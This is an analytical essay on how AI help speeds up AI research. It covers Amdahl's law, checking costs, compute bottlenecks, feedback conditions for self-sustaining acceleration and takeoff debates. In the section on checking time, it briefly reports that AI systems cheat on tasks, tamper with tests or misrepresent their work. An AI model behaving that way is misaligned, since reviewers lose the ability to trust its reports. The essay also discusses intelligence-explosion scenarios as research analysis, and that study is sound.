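When OpenAI's researchers could no longer use the chips for Astra, they apparently found other uses for them within days, and OpenAI says that colleagues' accounts support this. The figures come from one company and one week. They also measure computing rather than progress, and experiments on weaker models may have taught the researchers less. The restriction still served OpenAI's aim of containing a potentially dangerous model, because far less training of Astra took place.

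July's shutdown hit a service that many training runs shared, and the total computing used for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their work under the new controls. Limiting something that every model needs can reduce total computing, at least for a while, rather than mainly moving it elsewhere as a limit on one model does.

The same may be true of the whole industry. If one laboratory paused on its own, its customers and researchers could move to competitors, which could also buy the chips it would have bought. Nobody has measured how much of the work would move, but if the share were near 85%, the pause would change who builds the next AI systems much more than it would delay them.

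## Why AI need not outdo human researchers to speed up their work

Laboratories want automated researchers, but they can gain a lot from systems that fall well short of that. Much of a researcher's week goes on work that a less able colleague could do. If an AI system takes over some of it, the researcher has more time for the rest, even if the system could never choose a sensible experiment by itself. Time saved on single tasks doesn't carry over in full to whole projects, though, and AI progress usually speeds up by less than the research work does.

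### Six phases of research

Economists usually study automation by breaking jobs into tasks, because a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest to people. Their standard American reference is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs, but its descriptions are too broad to help much with AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) provides a finer list of more than 60 tasks at frontier companies, grouped into six phases. Envisioning's glossary entry on the list, *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), names the phases as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The examples below are illustrative and don't come from the list.

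| Phase | Typical work | Where a system weaker than a researcher saves time |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing which problem to pursue | Finding out what earlier experiments already showed |
| Design | Planning an experiment | Adapting a known design, noticing a missing comparison |
| Build | Writing code, making datasets | Writing most of the code from a description |
| Run | Starting and watching training runs | Reading logs all night, restarting a crashed run |
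| Analyse | Working out what the results mean | Drawing graphs, flagging odd data |
| Communicate | Telling colleagues what happened | Drafting the write-up |

Suppose a training run crashes at two in the morning and nobody notices until nine. A system that can only detect the crash and restart the run from its last saved copy saves seven hours, even without any understanding of why the training method works. In a more impressive example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days. Anthropic presumably chose a flattering case, but fixing faults like this is a regular part of the job.

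Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At level 2, a person still does most of the work and reviews everything, but AI meaningfully speeds up parts of it. Epoch AI says the ratings are subjective, but the scale shows that AI can speed up a task well before anyone could call it automated.

Researchers expected this pattern before coding agents became common. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*. All of them thought that automation over the following five years would concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. They described high-level planning as crucial but said it took up far less of their time than writing code, fixing errors and watching training runs.

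They disagreed widely about how much this would help. Two expected agents to turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments within five years, which could automate at least half of their current work. Another called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. Two years later, the optimists look closer to right about coding, since Willison notes that agents have quickly become popular even among OpenAI's own researchers.

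### Paleka on whole projects

Paleka, writing on the same blog as *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, argues that for now laboratories will gain more by combining people and AI, so that researchers get from an idea to a result sooner, than by having AI complete whole projects alone. He thinks it is a mistake to measure progress towards faster AI research by how large a project AI can complete alone, and that AI's weakness at whole projects doesn't show whether it is speeding up research.

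AI that was better at the tasks Paleka thinks developers can target directly, such as running experiments and checking code for bugs, would shorten this loop. So would a system that learned, over months of working with a researcher, what that person usually means by a vague instruction. These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time, and developers know how to produce examples and scores for them, so Paleka thinks large gains are possible without any new invention in machine learning.

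"Says nothing" is too strong, because a system that can finish a whole project has probably mastered most of these smaller tasks, and people will still have to spend time on the tasks it can't do. But Paleka is right that the two measures can diverge. A laboratory could double its researchers' output with a system that has never completed a project and would score zero on a test of whole projects.

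### The part that stays slow

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and AI makes 60% of the work ten times as fast. Those six weeks shrink to 0.6, but the other four stay the same. The project now takes 4.6 weeks, so it goes only about 2.2 times as fast.

In general, let the whole project take one unit of time, and let AI make a share *f* of it go *s* times as fast. The share that AI doesn't help with still takes 1 − *f*, and the rest now takes *f*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

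speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much faster a program gets when only part of it can run on many processors at once.

| What AI does to a ten-week project | Weeks needed | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Makes 60% of the work 10 times as fast | 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Does 60% of the work instantly | 4 | 2.5 |
| Makes 90% of the work 10 times as fast | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 5.3 |
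| Makes 60% 10 times as fast and the other 40% twice as fast | 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 | 3.8 |

Once AI is fast at part of the work, making it even faster there does little for the project as a whole. Making 60% of the work instant, rather than ten times as fast, raises the project's overall speed-up from 2.2 to only 2.5. Extending the tenfold speed-up to 90% of the work raises it to 5.3. As the last row shows, even mediocre help with the difficult 40% speeds up the project more than perfecting the help with the rest.

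In the first row, the work that AI doesn't help with takes up 87% of the remaining time. If that work consists of tasks few customers would pay for, such as comparing training methods, further by-product gains in coding will hardly shorten the project. The next large gain would then have to come from making AI better at those tasks, which gives laboratories a reason to target them deliberately.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) formally models the same two effects separately. In its model, research tasks are complements, meaning that doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Better technology improves efficiency, so each chip does more research work, and it improves capability, so the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. In the terms used above, the first effect roughly raises *s* and the second raises *f*.

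Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same steps, but they may change how they work. If building an experiment takes an hour instead of a week, a researcher can try five designs rather than perfecting one, so faster execution can replace some careful judgement. But it can also produce more than anyone has time to consider. Anthropic reports a sharp increase in new ideas, tools and simulations among its staff, far more than the company can pursue.

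### Time spent checking

The calculation so far assumes that nobody has to check what the AI did. Suppose instead that checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work by hand. In the ten-week project, people then spend 1.2 weeks checking the six weeks' worth of work the AI did, so the total rises from 4.6 weeks to 5.8 and the speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.7. If checking takes half as long as doing the work by hand, the speed-up is only 1.3, and if it takes nine tenths as long, there is no speed-up.

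An AI system that often fails can still be useful for tasks whose results are easy to check. Owen's interviewees considered debugging a good candidate for automation partly because it is easier to verify. Interpreting results requires much more reliability, since a plausible but wrong conclusion can send a team in the wrong direction for weeks. AI may also save less time than it appears to. Owen notes that researchers may need to know their code closely, in which case reading AI-written code could take up the hours they saved by not writing it.

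*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems also make checking harder by cheating on tasks or misrepresenting their work. A reviewer who suspects that the system tampered with the test has to check everything, not just the places where honest mistakes usually occur.

Laboratories can also hand some of the checking to AI. At Anthropic, where human review became a bottleneck, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its claude.ai website. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third of them is valuable, but the rest would still have got through.

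### Research judgement and "lossy" improvement

The need for judgement could be a more persistent limit on the speed-up than the need for checking. In an Interconnects essay forecasting "lossy self-improvement", Lambert argues that AI will become central to building AI but that friction will cancel much of the gain.

Lambert thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Karpathy recently released a tool called autoresearch, which lets agents run experiments to reduce a model's prediction error. Agents are good at improving a single number like this, but a model with a lower error is not necessarily more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other things. He also remembers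 the excitement about automated machine learning during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed how he worked.

A second source of friction is that agents are hard to use in large numbers. A researcher who directs three or four agents gains a lot. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert therefore expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. Company politics is another obstacle. People will still decide who gets computing power, and he doubts they will give billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems working alone.

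One reader of Interconnects asked in reply whether this friction is permanent or just today's bottleneck. Amdahl's law can't answer that, because it describes the effect of a given *f*, not whether *f* will grow. The limit of a few dozen agents applies to a person handing out tasks, and agents can already delegate to other agents. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem, but nobody yet knows with how many agents.

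Anthropic replies that judgement matters less often than the objection implies, because ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It estimates that setting directions is less than a tenth of the work, so it expects large gains even if Claude never acquires good taste. Owen's interviewees likewise said that planning takes little time. But the time a task takes may be a poor guide to its importance. If AI lets a team run ten times as many experiments but the team has only enough good ideas for twice as many, most of the extra experiments will be worth little.

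There is some evidence that AI's judgement is improving too. Anthropic took 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

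The comparison favors the models because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A system like this could give a stuck researcher a useful second opinion, but it isn't ready to replace the researcher. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, though the models tested and the model that judged them were all Anthropic's.

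Lambert accepts that AI speeds up research. He says that engineering is becoming automated and that better infrastructure lets laboratories run more experiments. He disagrees with Anthropic about how far the gains will go, particularly about whether AI will find the next fundamentally new approach.

### Numbers, speed and long hours

Once AI can do every research task as well as a human researcher, people no longer have to do the slow part. The AI wouldn't need to outperform the best researchers to speed up research, because a laboratory could run many copies that work quickly and without nights or weekends off. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level systems needed about as much computing to run as today's systems, one frontier developer's available computing could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies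 now employ. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise argues that automated researchers would soon outnumber leading human ones by orders of magnitude.

It is hard to imagine what so many researchers could achieve, so *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, considers what a company could achieve with much less labour. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing but very different amounts of labour. The table measures computing in H100-years, the work one Nvidia H100 chip does in a year.

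| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at the median of a frontier company | Like a frontier company's staff | All at the level of the world's best |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp resembles a frontier AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after full automation, with 200,000 AI researchers who each think 50 times as fast as a person. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in that speed.

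Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves in its week. Since the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, they argue that it should also speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold, with a best guess of around 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would get very little done but that AutomatedCorp would hardly beat NormalCorp has to explain why today's amount of labour happens to be the point where more labour stops helping.

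Chan and colleagues make a shorter version of the same argument. AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast, so it is at least plausible that a big increase in their number or speed would accelerate it.

The two steps might differ for several reasons. People in large teams get in each other's way, so Greenblatt and Lifland make SlowCorp's staff only a fifth the size of NormalCorp's but AutomatedCorp's 50 times the size. In effect, they assume that the difference in staff numbers alone changes useful labour roughly threefold at each step. They also assume that the copies think differently enough to find the best ideas, which sets aside Lambert's worry about similar models.

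SlowCorp may also look worse than it should. To use 10 million H100-years in one week, it would need more than 600,000 chips for each employee. A company suddenly given that many chips would struggle, because it would have built all its methods for a different balance of people and chips. A company that had always worked this way might have automated its routine experiments long ago. SlowCorp would then be closer to NormalCorp, and the comparison would support a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp.

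Another objection is that companies have already balanced labour against computing. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat. A farmer with a hundredth of the water would harvest far less, but a hundred times as much water on the same land would barely increase the harvest. They doubt that AI research works like this, because the computing it uses has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without reaching an obvious point where only one input mattered. However, that growth took over a decade, so researchers had time to adapt.

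### When experiments have to wait for chips

Whether AI research is like growing wheat depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Assume, to begin with, that

progress = √(labour × computing)

with both inputs starting at 1. If AI help makes the researchers as productive as 2.2 times as many people and the computing stays the same, progress goes √2.2, or about 1.5, times as fast. A hundred times the labour gives 10 times the progress, and a hundredth of it gives a tenth. Under this rule Greenblatt and Lifland are right to treat the steps up and down as mirror images.

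If progress is instead the harmonic mean of the two inputs, 2/(1/labour + 1/computing), it is harder to replace one with the other. With computing unchanged, cutting labour to a hundredth reduces progress to about a fiftieth, while multiplying labour by a hundred slightly less than doubles it. Someone who accepts this rule can believe both that SlowCorp would be far slower and that AutomatedCorp would gain little.

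Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which kind of rule is closer to the truth by estimating the elasticity of substitution from data. This is the percentage by which companies change their ratio of chips to people when the relative price changes by 1%. Chips and people replace each other easily if the elasticity is above 1, but a shortage of either limits what the other can contribute if it is below 1. The square-root rule has an elasticity of 1, and the harmonic mean has an elasticity of 0.5.

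The data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. In the basic model, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing was 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing. As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, companies bought far more of them per employee.

A second model used the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models, instead of raw computing power. These experiments had become more expensive as models grew, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Economic theory rules out a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

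So the same data support opposite conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right. The data are also weak. Their staff counts include people who don't do research. To estimate research computing, they applied one ratio to every company and year, based on OpenAI reportedly spending a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. As they acknowledge, this almost amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The ratio also fits badly with the estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing that year went to final training runs.

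Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives a better idea of how the bottleneck works in practice. It reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times the labour. Computing for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on extra computing of their own.

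| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 over the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3 over 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | About 3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly much more | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 over 3 years' worth, about 3 over 10 years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 over 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 over 10 years' worth |

Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments were already waiting for chips. Under the square-root rule, 900 times the labour would make progress 30 times as fast. All five gave lower figures, so they apparently think extra labour adds less to progress than the rule assumes. A speed-up of only 2 would imply an exponent on labour of about 0.1 instead of 0.5. If that exponent also held for small changes, 2.2 times the labour would speed up progress by just 8%.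 It may not hold, because a hundred extra researchers could help a small team far more than an enormous one.

They also suggested ways round the shortage, but disagreed about how well these would work. Abundant labour could remove subtle bugs, including experiments that answer the wrong question. Estimates of the gain in experiment speed ranged from 5% to fivefold. Abundant labour could also stop failing runs early and choose experiments more carefully, but one researcher thought that competent people already choose nearly as well as the noisy results allow. Improving the prompts and software around a finished model and adapting models to particular jobs both use little computing.

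Small experiments are the most promising way around limited computing power, since they are often held up more by coding time than by a lack of chips. One researcher thought that using them wherever possible would make experiments ten times as fast, while another estimated a speedup of only 5%. But some methods work only at large scale. Training on human feedback, for instance, may do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2 even though it helps GPT-4. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed, and note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments. If AI got better at such predictions, each chip would yield more useful evidence. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, being able to run reliable experiments at a thousandth of full size is equivalent to having a thousand times as much computing power.

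The interviews can't settle the matter, because they covered only five people, whom the interviewers found through their own professional contacts. Forethought thinks the interviewees best represent researchers who already expected fast progress. They were also imagining these workers before anyone had used a capable coding agent.

Running the AI workers also takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat the computing for running AI researchers and the computing for experiments as separate inputs, and a laboratory has to divide its supply between them. Greenblatt and Lifland assume AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its chips to run its AI researchers. The interviewees didn't have to consider this tradeoff, because the scenario provided the extra computing.

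### From faster research to faster AI progress

Research is only one source of better AI. If better algorithms account for half of AI progress and growth in computing accounts for the other half, faster research on algorithms speeds up only the first half. In the project where AI makes 60% of the work ten times as fast, the research goes 2.2 times as fast. Under the square-root rule, algorithms then improve 1.5 times as fast, so AI progress as a whole goes 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5, or about 1.2, times as fast. If checking reduces the research speedup from 2.2 to 1.7, the overall speedup falls to about 1.15.

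Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* makes the same adjustment for full automation. He assumes that computing keeps growing at a steady rate and that AI help doesn't set off self-sustaining acceleration. With inputs he calls quick best guesses, software progress is 3.3 times as fast and overall AI progress about 2.1 times as fast. The 3.3 is far below Greenblatt and Lifland's 20, probably in part because Davidson calculates a lasting rate of progress, while they consider the burst of progress when a vast workforce arrives all at once.

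Some delays would remain even then. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and a laboratory with a million researchers would still have to wait for the run to finish. Meanwhile, it could improve its existing model with further training or find methods that need shorter runs, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either could help.

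## When faster research becomes acceleration that sustains itself

If AI help doubles a laboratory's pace of research and the pace stays at that level for the next five years, the laboratory has had a one-off speed-up. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI keeps raising the pace with no more people or chips than before.

Deliberate effort can plausibly produce a one-off speed-up in research, since developers know how to train AI on many research tasks. But a laboratory could try very hard and still not achieve self-sustaining acceleration, which also requires each improvement in AI to help with the next one enough to make up for good ideas getting harder to find.

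### Adding up the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for acceleration with three elasticities:

- *p* is the response of new algorithmic progress to past progress. It is low if earlier discoveries make the next ones much harder to find.
- *q* is the response of new progress to AI capabilities.
- *s* is the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose efficiency rises by 1% while human labour and training compute stay the same. New progress changes by *p*% directly. Capabilities also rise by *s*%, which adds a further *q* × *s*% to new progress. Progress accelerates if

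*p* + *q* × *s* > 1

The total has to exceed 1 because growth is measured as a percentage of a rising level. A laboratory whose efficiency has gone from 100 to 200 must add twice as much each month as it did at 100 to keep growing at the same rate.

Without help from AI, only *p* remains. Historical studies of software and AI algorithms put *p* below 1, as it is in older industries. Acceleration therefore depends on whether AI's contribution is large enough to make up the difference.

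In the invented cases below, *p* is 0.4, *s* is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The top and bottom rows differ only in how much new progress responds to capabilities.

| Total feedback | First doubling | Sixth doubling | Eleventh doubling | Time for the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 10 years |
| Exactly 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
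| 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12 | 6 months | 4 months | 2.6 months | 3.5 years |

If the pattern in the bottom row continued, efficiency would become infinite after a little over six years. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. In practice, some limit would prevent this, and the elasticities would probably change long before then.

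Suppose the laboratory in the top row starts a big programme of targeted training that makes its research three times as fast. Its first doubling takes two months instead of six, and its first eight take a little over two years instead of almost seven. But each doubling still takes 15% longer than the one before, so the ninth is back to about six months. After eight doublings, the laboratory's algorithms are 256 times as efficient as at the start, but progress has been slowing the whole time.

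Effort can produce acceleration only if it raises one of the elasticities. For example, a laboratory might find that smarter models no longer help much because people still choose all the experiments. If the laboratory trained AI to choose them well, further gains in capability would help more, and *q* would rise.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition differently. He divides the strength of the feedback from AI by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number. Improvements compound if this number is above 1 and die away if it is below. In the invented cases, it would be 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and 0.72/0.6, or 1.2. In his basic model, more money, staff or computing speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress alone is not evidence of acceleration.

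In Burtsev's model, the strength of the feedback depends on how much of AI's potential contribution reaches the next system after people check, test and integrate it. A laboratory with efficient human reviewers could therefore have stronger feedback than an autonomous system whose work mostly fails its tests.

### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

Cunningham and colleagues use the few available figures to estimate whether AI companies meet the condition today. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort, and rearrange the condition:

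(return to research) × (response of research effort to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Assuming both triple each year, the return is 1.

The calculation assumes that a better algorithm raises capabilities as much as the equivalent increase in training compute. Each doubling of compute is associated with about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so one point corresponds to roughly 15% more compute, continuously compounded (an ordinary increase of 17%). With a return to research of 1, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Anthropic would have met this condition, for example, if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, had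 made its research 15% more productive.

The 9% comes from Anthropic's experience since February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

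On these figures, the feedback is a bit under 60% of the strength needed to make acceleration sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is probably lower, because the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. If Claude had only doubled their productivity, each point would have brought a gain of about 4%. Research effort also includes computing, so it rises by less than people's productivity.

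The estimate could also understate the feedback, because an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had produced no gain and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

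The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and research effort still grows threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, so 9% is enough. But research effort may also have been growing faster, now that OpenAI spends much more of its computing on internal coding, and this would push the threshold back up.

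The figures aren't quite comparable either, because users of Mythos Preview reported the fourfold gain, while the 16 points measure the distance to Opus 4.8. Both figures also describe a single company, although laboratories learn from one another. In Burtsev's model, two laboratories that each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone have a joint number of 1.1 if each passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other.

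Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in their note for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. I think the estimate is most useful for showing what to measure. The most informative experiment would be to give some researchers a better model than others and compare how much research each group gets done.

### If AI did all the research

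Writing for Forethought in 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether better software alone would make AI progress faster and faster if AI could already do all AI research and the supply of chips stopped growing.

One illustration uses an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI becomes efficient enough for the same chips to run two such researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months if the pattern continued. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers writing them.

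Eth and Davidson use *r* for the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. For image recognition, they cite an estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. They raise their overall guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out some improvements made after the main training run and most new capabilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing amount of computing power for their experiments.

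Their final range for *r* extends well above and below 1. They consider a software explosion "at least decently likely" but aren't confident either way. Cunningham and colleagues use essentially the same quantity, which they call the return to research, and set it at exactly 1. At that value, full automation would leave progress on the boundary between fading and accelerating. In their calibration, feedback is currently too weak to sustain acceleration because AI adds too little to research effort. The two analyses are therefore compatible, since feedback could be too weak today and strong enough once AI does all the research.

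Chan and colleagues derive the same condition for full automation. When AI becomes 1% more efficient to run, the same chips can run 1% more AI researchers, so the condition depends only on the returns to research. Before full automation, the feedback is weaker. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, efficiency and capability can't replace each other indefinitely, because the slower of the two eventually limits how fast research capacity grows. A laboratory that made its models far more efficient to run, but left people with the same tasks, would soon gain little from the extra copies.

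The estimates of *r* might also fall further once computing stops growing. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale of training, and would run out of them if the scale stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers may have found so many methods that work best on large training runs because they expected larger runs, and had little reason to look for methods that make better use of small ones. If computing stopped growing, they would have a reason to look, though nobody knows how much they would find.

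Progress could be dramatic even if the acceleration does not sustain itself. Eth and Davidson consider a case with an *r* of 0.7, in which software takes a month to double after full automation and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in 300 days. A government that stopped the growth of computing at full automation might still face a year of very fast progress.

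### From mediocre to great at self-improvement

Christiano argued in his essay on takeoff that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that even simple models of feedback don't behave so smoothly. He gave the example of a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next, and pointed to the "very huge gap in output behavior" between multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001.

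If a chain reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, practically none are left after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, there are about 22 million. But after only ten generations, there are about 990 neutrons in the first case and 1,010 in the second. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, so the difference soon becomes enormous, whereas a generation of AI models takes months. The comparison therefore supports expecting a sudden change in AI progress only if AI generations become very short, or if the factor rises far above 1 within a few generations.

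Burtsev reaches a similar result. In his model, an improvement helps research only after a delay, when it reaches a successor system. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, a small gain can grow by at most 20% every six months, however much research the laboratory does in that time. The threshold matters, as Yudkowsky says, but a system that has just passed it would look much like one that hasn't.

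Yudkowsky's larger conclusion depends on AI going from mediocre to great in a very short time. He suggested a month, or possibly an hour. People took about 10,000 years to go from mediocre at improving their mental tools to barely able to build AI, which is almost no time on an evolutionary timescale. He also thinks AI has advantages that people lacked, because it can read its own code, test changes on copies of itself and run on more chips. In one of his scenarios, developers see an AI improve itself, get excited and give it ten times the computing power.

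Christiano's argument depends on the gap being long enough for weaker systems to change the industry first. He said that once AI has made the whole field twice as productive, it might take another six months to double productivity again, and then three. This process also accelerates, and if the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into a single year. The disagreement is mostly about how much warning people would get before that year.

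AI progress can be continuous and still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but steep. The article describes an earlier model of Davidson's in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and clearly superhuman AI follows within another year.

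Coding agents have been helping to build their successors since 2025, but no AI system has yet designed a successor by itself. If these agents count as mediocre at self-improvement, the one-month gap Yudkowsky predicted was much too short. He could answer that they are only tools and that a system able to redesign itself will be a different kind of prototype, but then his prediction would be hard to test before that prototype exists.

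### Growth spurts

Feedback can be strong enough to accelerate progress and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training much more than others, and that this will cause temporary "growth spurts".

Amdahl's law applies to the cost of training as well as to researchers' time. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it only to $50.5 million, so overall efficiency can never more than double. Progress stalls once the other process accounts for nearly all the cost, although the rapid early gains could look like the start of self-sustaining acceleration.

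A spurt can also end because what AI is improving is already close to its limit. A kernel that runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

This is especially a problem for targeted training, which works best where scoring is quick and cheap. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with that kind of work, such as making models cheaper to run, than with designing new models. A laboratory could therefore put most of its effort into the tasks where gains run out first. More training on those tasks wouldn't prolong the spurt. The laboratory would have to make AI better at the part of the work that is holding progress back, which it may not know how to do.

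The stall may be temporary. In Burtsev's model, self-amplification ends as a research approach nears its limits, but a major scientific advance can create new room for improvement. One of the main disputes is whether AI could make such an advance.

### Better at algorithms, but not at everything

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop, so progress in algorithms could accelerate while AI's ability to run a company or treat patients improves at an ordinary pace.

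Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them. In the invented case where the total feedback was 1.12, suppose that each 1% gain in efficiency also reduces the response of broad capabilities to algorithms by 0.2%. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.12 − 0.2 = 0.92, so their growth slows even as algorithms improve faster and faster. This might happen if AI had plenty of data for learning how to improve algorithms but too little for learning other work.

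In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research will not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks AI systems improving themselves in an isolated data centre would keep getting better at tests, but not at the real tasks the tests are meant to represent.

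Reed starts from the premise that AI mostly gets good at what it can practise. Programmers left a huge record of their work online because that work consists of text. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job. Reed compares training on such material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

Reed argues that even if better algorithms let AI learn from much less data, they won't help where the relevant data don't exist. He thinks, for example, that no AI company has much information about which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's army.

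He also doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap, because an AI can't check a simulation of work it doesn't understand. Even in programming, he notes, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. Some facts, such as what customers will choose, don't exist until people choose. He concludes that AI companies will have to deploy their systems throughout the economy, which takes time and money.

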